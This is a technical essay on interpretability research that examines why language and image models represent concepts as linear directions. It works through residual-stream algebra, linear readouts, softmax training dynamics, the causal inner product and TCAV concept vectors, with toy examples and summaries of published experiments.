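The shares add up to 9, which is also the dot product of (1, 2, 0) with the final stream, (3, 3, 1). The first number can stand for gender. Layer 1 detects "queen" and writes "female" there, and layer 3 reads it. Layer 2 doesn't read or change that number, though it erases part of the third number.

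Researchers use the same split on full-sized models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models choose between two labels after seeing labelled examples in a prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 attention heads supplied half of the direct swing between the labels, and 46 heads supplied 80%. The paper notes that this method credits the last component to write a contribution, not the earlier component whose information it used. In the table, for example, layer 3 gets 4 points for acting on information from layer 1.

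### Why addition might favour directions

In a plain network, only the next layer receives a layer's output. Layer 5 could store gender in a new form, and only layer 6 would have to adapt. In a residual network, every later layer receives what layer 5 writes, along with everything earlier layers wrote. If layer 5 rotated the gender direction, every later layer that relied on the old direction would produce errors. Gradient descent should therefore tend to keep a representation that already works.

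People who design transformers by hand follow a similar rule. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such designs, explains that when there is no need to save space, each layer typically adds only to components of the stream that are still zero, so earlier results stay available. Without the residual connection, attention can discard those results. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) proves this for a small transformer that stores a set of items as the sum of their vectors. In versions without normalisation, removing the residual connections cut accuracy from about 91% to 84.4%.

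Addition helps explain why concepts are linear, which stability alone doesn't, since a stable code could still be a curve. If two layers each detect evidence that a film review is positive, and both write along the same direction, their contributions add up. Addition works less well when the days of the week are arranged in a circle. If one layer wrote the point for Monday and another wrote the point for Wednesday, the sum would point towards Tuesday. An additive stream therefore suits concepts that come in degrees, such as sentiment, better than a choice between seven days.

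Unlike theories based on the final readout, this argument also covers the middle layers, where directions tend to be clearest.

Real residual streams have too few dimensions for every layer to write in its own space, so many writes must overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Additive writes don't automatically erase each other, but they can interfere. A layer can also learn to erase, and some neurons appear to clear space by reading a direction and writing its negative.

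### A residual network as a collection of paths

The algebra suggests that a residual network is a bundle of shorter networks. With two layers, the final vector is

h = e + f₁(e) + f₂(e + f₁(e))

If f₂ were linear, the last term would split into f₂(e) + f₂(f₁(e)). The input would then have four paths to the output: through neither layer, the first only, the second only, or both. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, so n layers give 2ⁿ. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed this view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* and tested it by damaging trained image classifiers.

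They first deleted single blocks (groups of layers with one residual connection around them) from a network with 54 blocks. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, but deleting any one layer from VGG, a convolutional network without residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network raised its error rate from about 6% to about 20%, and the error rate also rose gradually as they shuffled the blocks more.

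A block can keep working after another is removed or moved only if the two represent information in largely the same way. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) argue in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* that deletion is possible because adjacent blocks "operate in the same feature space". But they also found a less interesting reason for the resilience, which is that most later blocks change the activation vector only slightly, so removing one has little effect on the others. In two of their four networks, the first block changed the vector far more, by up to twice its length, and removing it was catastrophic.

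The division into paths is also not exact. In the three-layer example, layer 3's neuron has a threshold of 2. The embedding contributes 1 to its input, and layer 1 contributes 2. Only together do they exceed the threshold, so layer 3's 4 points belong to no single path. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sum over layers is always exact, but the full split into 2ⁿ paths leaves a remainder unless the layers are linear.

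Gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, do flow along these paths. Veit and colleagues found that almost all the gradient in their 54-block network came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. The path view is therefore a better guide to how residual networks learn than to how a trained one computes its output.

### Linear in what?

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, questions the inference that the residual stream is linear because layers add to it. The final vector is the sum of the layers' contributions, so it is linear in them. But adding a steering vector at one layer also changes what later layers contribute, and not necessarily in proportion to the steering vector's size.

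In the example, suppose someone steers the network by adding an amount to the first number after layer 1.

| Amount added | Direct change in score | Change through layer 3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| +1 | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| +2 | +2 | +8 | +10 |

The score rises by 10 for +2 and falls by 6 for −2, whereas a linear effect would be equal and opposite. Residual connections guarantee only the values in the second column. They carry the added vector forward, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* says, but they don't limit how later layers respond to it. In the example, the effect is proportional only while layer 3's neuron stays above its threshold.

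Hewitt adds that the final vector of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others. If being a weighted sum made the residual stream "deeply linear", every neural network would be deeply linear. This objection succeeds against the general claim, but the weights still make a practical difference, because a plain network has no direct route like the one in the second column. However, a direct route for a vector doesn't ensure that any concept lies along that vector.

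Reading through a matrix also doesn't require a concept to have a direction. Suppose the stream contains two numbers, x and y, each either +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they are equal. No linear probe on x and y can read this concept, but two neurons can, because ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ. A layer can therefore use a concept that has no direction in the stream, just as language models with residual streams can use the circle of weekdays.

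Normalisation further complicates the split. Before the readout, many transformers divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries. For (3, 3, 1) this is about 2.52, so the score of 9 becomes 3.58 and layer 3's share becomes 1.59. But removing layer 3's contribution also reduces the root mean square to 1.91, so the score falls to 2.61, a drop of only 0.97. The split therefore overstates the layer's direct effect by almost two-thirds.

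Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis, along with MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much normalisation matters in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). When they split the model's output scores between attention heads, the average error was 49% of the true direct effect. Replacing normalisation with a fixed scaling and briefly retraining the model eliminated this error but made the model perform slightly worse. The change did not improve the accuracy of a second method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between prompts. That method also depends on the later layers, whose other non-linear functions probably cause its remaining error.

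Even an exact measure of a component's direct effect on a token's score can differ from its total effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later attention heads can cancel what an earlier head wrote, sometimes so strongly that the earlier head's total effect has the opposite sign from its direct effect. An MLP can also turn a vector with no direct effect on a token's score into one that raises it.

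One well-known measurement seems to support a stronger kind of linearity, largely because each layer changes the residual stream only slightly. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that a linear map predicts each layer's activations from the previous layer's with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The score fell considerably when they looked only at what each layer added. If a layer added a vector a tenth as long as the stream, and no linear map could predict any of it, the score would still be 0.99.

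The near-linearity also weakens when a block's inputs change. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks. Steering changes those inputs too, so a good linear fit on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that a steering vector will have a proportional effect.

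### Easier to learn

Hewitt's note leaves room for a better argument, that a residual network can represent concepts in any shape but training tends to find directions. Hewitt writes that residual connections "very likely" make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, which could explain why steering works as well as it does.

The neuron count in the earlier example gives one reason. Reading a concept that has a direction takes one neuron, whereas reading whether x and y were equal took two. An attention head can copy a direction to another token without any neurons. The general idea is that networks tend to use information they can retrieve with little computation. Lee and colleagues trace this idea to a 2023 proposal by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, and call it largely speculative.

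Jastrzębski and colleagues offer a more precise mechanism. If a block adds a small vector F(h) to h, the training loss changes by approximately

F(h) · ∇loss(h)

where ∇loss(h) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it should push each block to write in roughly the opposite direction. They measured the angle in image classifiers and found the predicted sign in every block, most strongly in the later ones.

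That still doesn't explain why the gradient should point along a concept. Near the output, its direction depends on the readout. With cross-entropy loss and a stream that feeds straight into a linear readout, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is a weighted sum of the readout's class vectors. It points towards the correct class's vector and away from those of wrong classes that the network considers likely. Late blocks would then write along class directions, but only because the readout defined those directions. A residual stream with a non-linear readout might not produce the same result.

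The closest experimental test of the learning argument concerns weights rather than concepts. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained 16-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits. They found the input direction that each layer's weight matrix responds to most strongly, then measured how well these directions matched between neighbouring layers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random directions would score about 0.05.

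| Network | Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections, ReLU | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Residual connections, no non-linear function | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| No residual connections, ReLU | 0.36 | 72.7% |
| No residual connections, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 0.23 | 93.9% |

Residual connections help layers learn a shared set of directions. They pass nearly the same error signal to neighbouring layers, so the similarity between those layers' gradients was already 0.95 before the first weight update. Poor training can't fully explain the low scores of networks without residual connections, since the GELU network reached 93.9% accuracy.

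The second row is a problem for any account that relies on addition alone. Without a non-linear function, one network's alignment reached 0.99 early in training and then fell to about 0.19. In a purely linear network, each layer's coordinates can rotate without affecting the output if neighbouring layers compensate, and they drifted apart under Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights. With ReLU, such rotations raise the loss, so non-linear functions help keep the code stable even though they undermine the algebraic argument.

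Llama-3.1-8B shows similar alignment in most matrices that read from the stream (0.61 to 0.82) and in those that write to it (0.70 to 0.89). But a shared set of coordinates could contain circles as well as lines, and Jeong and colleagues did not test whether any concept was represented as a direction.

Training has also produced structure that does not follow from the architecture's algebra. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix connected to it, leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged, so no individual coordinate should be special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained transformers do have special coordinates. It rules out normalisation and rounding errors as the cause and provisionally attributes them to the optimiser Adam, which scales the update to each coordinate separately.

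The layout of the network isn't enough to explain how directions develop during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out the full course of training for a minimal linear network. The consistency of the concept directions depended on the geometry of both the inputs and the target outputs, the network's depth and the size of its initial weights. In an extension to non-linear networks, the choice of non-linear function also mattered. By that account, data and architecture together shape the directions through training.

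The case for the residual stream is therefore a claim about what networks learn, and only experiments can settle it. A good test would be to train networks with and without residual connections on the same data, keep the readout fixed, and compare concept directions at matching depths and similar accuracy. This is difficult with transformers. When Jeong and colleagues removed the residual connections from a small one, its perplexity rose from 42 to 1,700, so we could learn little from its activations about a working language model. The test is more practical with convolutional networks, which can train without residual connections at depths of up to 15 or 20 layers.

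## The case for the linear readout and the training objective

A network without residual connections still has a linear readout, so the architecture view can appeal to the readout even where the argument from addition fails. Suppose a language model has to choose between "king" and "queen". If h is the last activation vector, and u_king and u_queen are the readout vectors of the two words, then

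score(queen) − score(king) = (u_queen − u_king)·h

Softmax makes this difference equal to the log odds of one word against the other. If the model reliably chooses the right word, the sign of a weighted sum of its activations gives the ruler's gender. The difference between the two readout vectors is therefore a linear probe that needs no separate training. The same reasoning applies to any distinction a model makes by choosing between two tokens, whatever kind of network computed h.

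This guarantee is solid, but it applies only to the last layer. It shows that a probe can read the concept there, but not that the concept varies along a single direction.

### A theorem about linear interfaces

Saurez and colleagues build a theorem about transformers on this kind of reasoning. They assume four things about the network:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- Attention heads copy information through fixed matrices, and the unembedding is also a matrix.
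- The same parameters apply at every position in the text.
- Token scores are a linear function of the last activation vector.

The theorem concerns "communicable" features. A feature f assigns a value to every context c, such as the country that a text refers to. To be communicable, it must take the same value in at least two different contexts, and there must be a list of weights φ such that

φ·(W h(c)) = s(f(c)) for every context c

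where W is the matrix that reads the activations and s turns each value of the feature into a number. The theorem concludes that the information about f lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on context. "I went to Paris" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" must express France in the same part of activation space.

The proof combines φ and W into a single weight vector w, so that w·h(c) = s(f(c)). If two contexts refer to the same country, w·h is the same for both, so their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The only difference between France and Spain that affects this readout is therefore along w, which depends on the feature and the network's parameters but not on the context.

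The definition of a communicable feature already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. Its equation is the condition for a perfect linear probe, so the theorem starts from concepts that a linear function can read and can't show that a network must represent any given concept that way. The definition also needs to require that s assign a different number to each value of the feature. As written, φ could be a list of zeros and s a constant, which would make every feature communicable.

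The vector that reads a concept stays the same across contexts, but the step from one value of the concept to another can change. In the earlier four-word example with an interaction, a probe could read every word's gender, so gender is communicable, but the gender steps were not parallel. Their cosine similarity is (b − c)/(b + c), where b is the strength of gender and c is the strength of the interaction. If b and c are equal, the steps are at right angles, and a steering vector taken from one pair would transfer poorly to the other.

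Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no concept needs only a single direction. Their proof uses one representative vector per value, such as the average of its examples. Any two averages lie on a line, so the yes-or-no result holds however the individual examples are arranged. For the days of the week, the limit is six dimensions, but arranging them in a circle takes only two.

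The framework still goes beyond the simple argument about "king" and "queen" because it covers attention as well as the unembedding, so it has some bearing on the middle layers. It also shows that normalisation turns a fixed direction into another fixed direction, because normalisation only subtracts the mean, divides the vector by one number and rescales each coordinate by a fixed weight. The direction's strength, however, then depends on everything else in the vector.

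Saurez and colleagues also argue that it is efficient for words to share directions. A model with about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions can't give every token a direction at right angles to all the others. Tokens can share directions for attributes such as "mammal" and "European" with little interference, because these attributes rarely matter in the same context. This argument depends on the data as much as on the readout, since attributes must be common to many words but rarely active together.

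In their main test, they used a class name's activations as a concept direction and classified descriptions that didn't contain the name. With the best attention head for each task, Llama 3 8B correctly identified 83% of countries from a choice of five and 84% of animals from a choice of six classes. The figures for GPT-2 Small were only 38% and 25%. Reporting the best of many heads inflates these scores. Since all four models in the test are transformers trained on text, the results can't separate the effect of the readout from that of the data.

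### Division modulo 97

A more direct test is to remove the linear readout. Saurez and colleagues did this with a transformer that learned division modulo 97, where numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1.

The transformer had two layers, with an MLP in place of the final matrix. The researchers trained a linear probe on the MLP's input activations and blocked the probe's error signal from reaching the transformer, so that training the probe couldn't change those activations. On validation problems, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the linear probe reached about 20%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

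In that run, the number embeddings were scattered. Transformers that learn modular arithmetic often arrange numbers around circles instead, a pattern known as Fourier structure, because addition then becomes rotation. Division can work the same way. Every non-zero number is a power of 5 modulo 97, and dividing two numbers subtracts their exponents. A linear readout can pick an answer off a circle. If the answer is at angle θ, a candidate at angle α gets the score

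cos α · cos θ + sin α · sin θ = cos(α − θ)

The left side is a weighted sum of the answer's two coordinates, and the score is highest for the right candidate.

With some random seeds, the network did develop Fourier structure, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. The paper does not give the number of seeds. Every run had a residual stream, so the stream did not guarantee linear structure, even in a network that had learned the task. Every run also used the same task, which counts somewhat against the claim that any capable model finds the same directions. But a division table is much less redundant than ordinary text, in which many words carry evidence about the same concept.

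The paper reports no matching runs with a linear readout, so it is unclear whether one would have produced the structure every time. Such runs would be more informative about whether the circle always appears than about probe accuracy, which is known in advance because a linear readout with 95% accuracy is itself a linear probe with 95% accuracy.

The result also has a more modest interpretation. A standard MLP ends with a matrix, which here produces the 97 scores, so a linear probe on the activations just before that matrix would reach 95%. In effect, the researchers moved the linear readout one layer later, and their probe failed at what had become a middle layer. The MLP may simply have computed the last step of the division. A linear readout forces the answer into linear form at the layer it reads, but the experiment shows that the answer can take a quite different form one layer earlier.

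### When two steps are parallel

At the last layer, a stricter question is when the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". An exact condition comes from Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*. The steps between the readout vectors are parallel if and only if there is a fixed number β such that, in every context,

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = β · log(P(woman) / P(man))

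Each log ratio is the dot product of a step with the context's activation vector. If two steps have proportional dot products with every context's vector, they must be parallel, at least in the dimensions that affect the scores. Real text meets this condition only roughly. In a report of a chess game, for example, "queen" may be much more likely than "king" even if both players are men.

The condition refers only to probabilities, so any network can compute the context's vector, as long as the last step is a dot product followed by softmax. Marconato and colleagues also prove that if two models of this kind assign the same probabilities, then under certain conditions a concept that a linear probe can read in one model can also be read by a linear probe in the other, even if their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. This supports the data view, because once the readout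 is linear, the statistics of the next token determine which concepts have parallel steps, and the design of the earlier layers matters only through those statistics.

The result requires two models to have exactly the same output probabilities, which separately trained models never quite do. It also doesn't constrain any part of the activations that the readout ignores, so the network can distort those parts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also starts from next-token prediction and derives related results for steering, which it treats as a change in the probability that a concept is present given the text.

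### Why gradient descent aligns the steps

Text doesn't satisfy exact proportionality, so that can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues show how training could make the steps parallel anyway. In their mathematical model, each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept, and a context determines some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The model computes token probabilities by applying a softmax to the dot products between the context's vector and the token vectors.

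Suppose that in the training data, the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then all gender steps have the same dot product with each of those contexts' vectors, so the steps match within the space those vectors span. The odds are constant in this way when the concepts are statistically independent. If the probability of gender depends directly on n other concepts, the steps can span up to 2ⁿ dimensions.

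Contexts that settle gender provide a different mechanism, which doesn't need independence. Let f_F be the vector for a context that makes the person female, f_M the vector for one that makes the person male, and Δ the step from "man" to "woman". In the female context, "man" should have a probability of zero. The ratio of its probability to that of "woman" is exp(−Δ·f_F), which gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps lengthening Δ to reduce

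exp(−Δ·f_F) + exp(Δ·f_M)

This is the loss of a linear classifier that separates f_F from f_M. Earlier work proved that gradient descent turns such a classifier towards the direction that separates the points by the widest margin. That direction depends on the two contexts, not the pair of words, so the step from "king" to "queen" turns towards it as well.

For example, let f_F be (2, 1) and f_M be (−2, 1). The widest-margin direction is (1, 0), because the contexts differ only in the first coordinate. Suppose the two steps start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and gradient descent changes them in very small increments.

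| Length along (1, 0) | "man" to "woman" | "king" to "queen" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.66) | (1, −0.66) | 0.39 |
| 2 | (2, 0.42) | (2, −0.42) | 0.92 |
| 4 | (4, 0.16) | (4, −0.16) | 0.997 |

The steps end up almost parallel, mainly because the shared part keeps growing. But each further unit of growth takes roughly eight times as long as the one before.

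In practice, training also moves the context vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if all the vectors start at right angles to each other and those of the same kind have equal lengths, training turns f_F − f_M towards the direction of the token steps. Two contexts that differ in one concept then differ along that concept's direction, as steering requires. The proof covers only a small part of next-token prediction, in which each context determines only one concept.

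The directions a model learns depend on which contexts it is trained on. In an example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on contexts that fixed the values of the first two together. Changing the second concept then moved the representation in different directions depending on the value of the first. Separating the two concepts also required training contexts that fixed the value of one but not the other.

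The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts. For each run, they generated a random network of dependencies between the concepts, hid some of the values, and trained the model to predict the complete lists. Steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.997 between tokens and 0.97 to 0.985 between contexts. The similarity between token steps and context steps was 0.97 to 0.99. Because the dependencies were random, independence between concepts can't explain the linear structure. The structure also remained when the researchers left out some contexts or tokens, or trained with the Adam optimiser.

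LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with most unrelated concepts.

Data, training and architecture each supply part of this explanation:

| Ingredient | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that settle one concept and leave others open | Data | Separate each concept's step from the others |
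| Softmax, cross-entropy and gradient descent | Training objective and optimiser | Push every step for a concept towards the same direction |
| A score that is a dot product | Architecture | Makes the boundary between contexts flat |

Linear structure depends partly on architecture because of the dot product, although Jiang and colleagues claim it is fully independent. If a non-linear network scored each pair of vectors instead, training would still push the probability of "man" towards zero after a female context, but the boundary could curve. The modulo-97 experiment fits this account, since gradient descent often found a solution that no linear probe could read.

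Cross-entropy may not be essential. Yang and colleagues get parallel steps from a linear network trained on squared error, where the result depends on how cleanly the inputs and targets separate a concept from its interactions. Let q_in be the strength of the interaction in the inputs divided by the strength of the concept, which was c/b in the four-word example, and let q_out be the same ratio for the targets. After training, the cosine similarity between steps is

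(1 − √(q_in · q_out)) / (1 + √(q_in · q_out))

The steps are perfectly parallel if either ratio is zero, and the similarity is one third if both are ½. Labels for separate attributes, such as shape and colour, have no interaction, so q_out is zero. Next-token targets are noisier, which makes the inputs matter more, as does ReLU. In a simplified case, clean targets give parallel steps only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the concept.

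### Angles between concepts

Softmax scores do not determine the angle between two concepts, because a change of coordinates can alter angles without changing any score. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure of angle that takes meaning into account. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as gender and language, are at right angles. In practice, they compute it as

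⟨v, v′⟩ = v · C⁻¹v′

where C is the covariance matrix of the readout vectors across the vocabulary.

Suppose the toy vectors from earlier, "man" (1, 2), "woman" (3, 1), "king" (4, 5) and "queen" (6, 4), are readout vectors. The gender step, (2, −1), and the royalty step, (3, 3), have an ordinary dot product of 3, so they are not at right angles. Multiplying the gender step by C⁻¹ gives (4/3, −4/3), which is proportional to the probe weights (1, −1) and at right angles to the royalty step. Adding this new vector to the activations before the readout has a different effect from adding the original gender step.

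| Vector added | Change for "man" | "woman" | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender step, (2, −1) | 0 | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Corrected direction, (1, −1) | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |

The gender step and the corrected direction both favour women over men, but the gender step also favours royals over commoners. The corrected direction changes only gender. The causal inner product thus turns a difference between output words into a vector that can steer the context.

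Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between words in matched pairs aligned with a common direction much better than the differences between words in random pairs did. They then steered the model towards female on the prompt "Long live the". At the highest strength, the model's five most likely next words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

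They also found that most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA-2 7B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. Lee and colleagues note that rescaling by the covariance can also make random vectors nearly orthogonal. The steering results do not depend on these angles, because they measure changes in the output.

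*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. Both versions of the theory describe the last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The causal inner product is one choice from that family, and its definition leaves some freedom in how to scale each concept.

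### The unexplained middle layers

The theories based on softmax describe the vector that enters the readout, but experiments usually find the clearest directions much earlier. Lee and colleagues collect the evidence. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In a 28-layer model, they worked best at layer 15 for behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through the layers. The non-linear exceptions come most often from the last layer, where the theories should apply best.

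Some of this gap may arise because the studies examine different concepts. Park and colleagues study concepts that distinguish one output word from another, such as gender, plural forms and translation. Many of the middle-layer experiments concern properties of a whole passage, such as truthfulness or political perspective, which may have little effect on the next word.

The last layers also have a narrower function. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of research that compares language models with brain activity, describes a proposal that final layers become too closely tuned to the pretraining task. In multilingual models, the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then fell. If a film review continues "I watched it with", the next word is probably "my" whether the review is good or bad, so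 sentiment does little to help the last layer predict it. Later words may still depend on sentiment, but attention can retrieve it from earlier layers, and no attention head reads the last layer's output.

This explains why a concept might fade near the end, but not why it was linear in the middle. Attention could help explain that, because heads copy information through fixed matrices, so a direction at one position in the text becomes a fixed direction at another. But a matrix can also copy a concept represented as a circle, and MLPs can read concepts that have no direction. Saurez and colleagues also exclude the part of attention that determines which positions a head reads from, which multiplies pairs of activation vectors and so isn't linear.

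The residual stream can extend the last-layer theories to earlier layers. It gives middle layers a direct route to the readout, so training should favour outputs that the readout can use. Applying the unembedding directly to middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, does give rough predictions of the next token. But this argument suggests that directions should become clearer towards the last layer, which is the opposite of what happens for sentiment or truthfulness.

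Yang and colleagues' theory covers hidden layers but has the same problem. In their deep linear networks, the alignment of a concept's steps changes steadily from the inputs to the last layer, with no peak in between. If the similarity between steps is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, it reaches 0.57 in the hidden layer of a network with only one, and 0.74 in the last hidden layer of a network with five. In the image models they tested, alignment also increased with depth.

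They did find that the non-linear function itself weakens directions. They proved that ReLU and one smooth alternative can't make positively aligned steps more parallel and usually make them less so. When they removed the non-linear function from the last MLP before the measurement in Gemma 4 E2B, steps became more parallel for all 18 translation concepts, and probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. But the middle layers contain such functions too, so this doesn't explain the peak either.

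Other researchers have used information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers give better general-purpose representations. Lee and colleagues point out that it is still unclear why those representations should be *linear*. The readout and the training objective explain much about the final vector, but linear directions in the middle layers need a further explanation, which could be the data, the residual stream or the way later layers read their input. Image classifiers can help separate these explanations because they normally have a linear readout even when they lack residual connections.

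## Concept directions in convolutional networks without residual connections

AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and Inception v3 are convolutional image classifiers without a residual stream, meaning that they don't add a layer's input back to its output. In AlexNet and VGG, each layer's output replaces its input. GoogLeNet and Inception v3 concatenate the outputs of several parallel branches. All four networks still end in a linear readout.

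If concept directions depended on addition between layers, convolutional networks without residual connections should have few of them, especially in the middle layers, where no running sum preserves a direction. If the readout is responsible, directions for the classes should be clearest at the last layer and may be weaker in earlier layers. If the training data is responsible, the networks should have directions for any concept that leaves a strong statistical pattern in photographs, even if it is not one of the classes. Studying these networks can therefore show whether concept directions need a residual stream, but it is less useful for separating the effect of the readout from that of the data, because all of them have both.

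### From example photos to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when GoogLeNet labels a photo "zebra". In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the analyst first takes each photo's activations in a convolutional layer, which form a grid with many numbers at each position, and flattens them into one long vector. The analyst then trains a classifier on these vectors to separate photos of striped objects from random photos. The classifier gives a concept activation vector, v, which has length 1 and points towards the striped photos.

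The next step is to measure whether moving along v changes the zebra score. Write h(a) for that score as a function of the layer's activations a. The sensitivity for one photo is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. In effect, S measures the result of steering by a tiny amount. The analyst calculates S for many photos of zebras, and the share with a positive S is the TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors".

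For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the rest of the network computes

zebra score = 3 · ReLU(a₁ − 1) − a₂

If a₁ is above 1, the gradient is (3, −1) and S is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. If a₁ is below 1, the gradient is (0, −1) and S is −0.8. If three out of four zebra photos have a₁ above 1, the TCAV score is 0.75.

Here S differs between photos only because of the ReLU. If no non-linear function follows a layer, the gradient is the same for every photo, so the TCAV score for a single vector is exactly 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the final convolutional layer for this reason.

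A linear classifier will also find a boundary between two sets of random photos, so every result needs a baseline. The original method repeats the procedure with new random photos, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare that average with the scores of vectors that separate two random sets, which usually average close to 0.5.

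A concept activation vector varies with the random photos used to compute it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments confirmed the result in GoogLeNet, which has no residual connections, and in networks that have them, such as ResNet-50. With enough random examples, the vector is therefore reproducible in both kinds of network.

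The TCAV score is less reliable. In most of their experiments, its variance stopped falling as N grew, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If a photo's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign and switch the photo's contribution between 0 and 1. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value changes around zero. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 rather than 1 and 0.

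The two groups disagree about how to use a limited supply of photos to score a concept's influence, but not about whether the concept has a direction. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the photos among several vectors and averaging the TCAV scores, while Schnoor and colleagues argue for using all of them for one vector. Schnoor and colleagues show that, if the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, a suitable α gives the same average score with no greater variance.

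### Stripes, aprons and pinstripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* applied the method to all layers of GoogLeNet and the last few of Inception v3, using colours, textures, objects, gender and race as concepts. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines, and "female" for aprons. Arms mattered for dumbbells, even though that test used only 30 photos of each concept. Repeated runs also ruled out a misleadingly high score for dots in the zebra class at one layer of GoogLeNet.

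Colours were easy to read throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to read in deeper layers. These results count against the claim that concept directions need a residual stream. Some of the concepts, such as "striped" and "female", were also not classes that the readout had to separate.

But a vector's label may not describe what it represents. When the researchers ranked photos of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. The classifier can use anything that separates the two sets of photos, including a texture or background that often accompanies the concept.

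*Probing the Probes* (2025) trained vectors without any examples of the target concept. They still classified the concept correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary concept activation vectors. The ordinary vector for "car" also appeared to respond to vegetation and stretches of road. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has a direction for the labeled concept.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trace part of the problem to the classifier's weights, which also adjust for signals unrelated to the concept. In the earlier word example, the probe weights (1, −1) differed from the gender direction (2, −1) in the same way. The researchers instead use the difference between the average activations of the two sets. This removes distortions caused by the classifier, but it can't separate cars from roads if every photo of a car includes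 a road.

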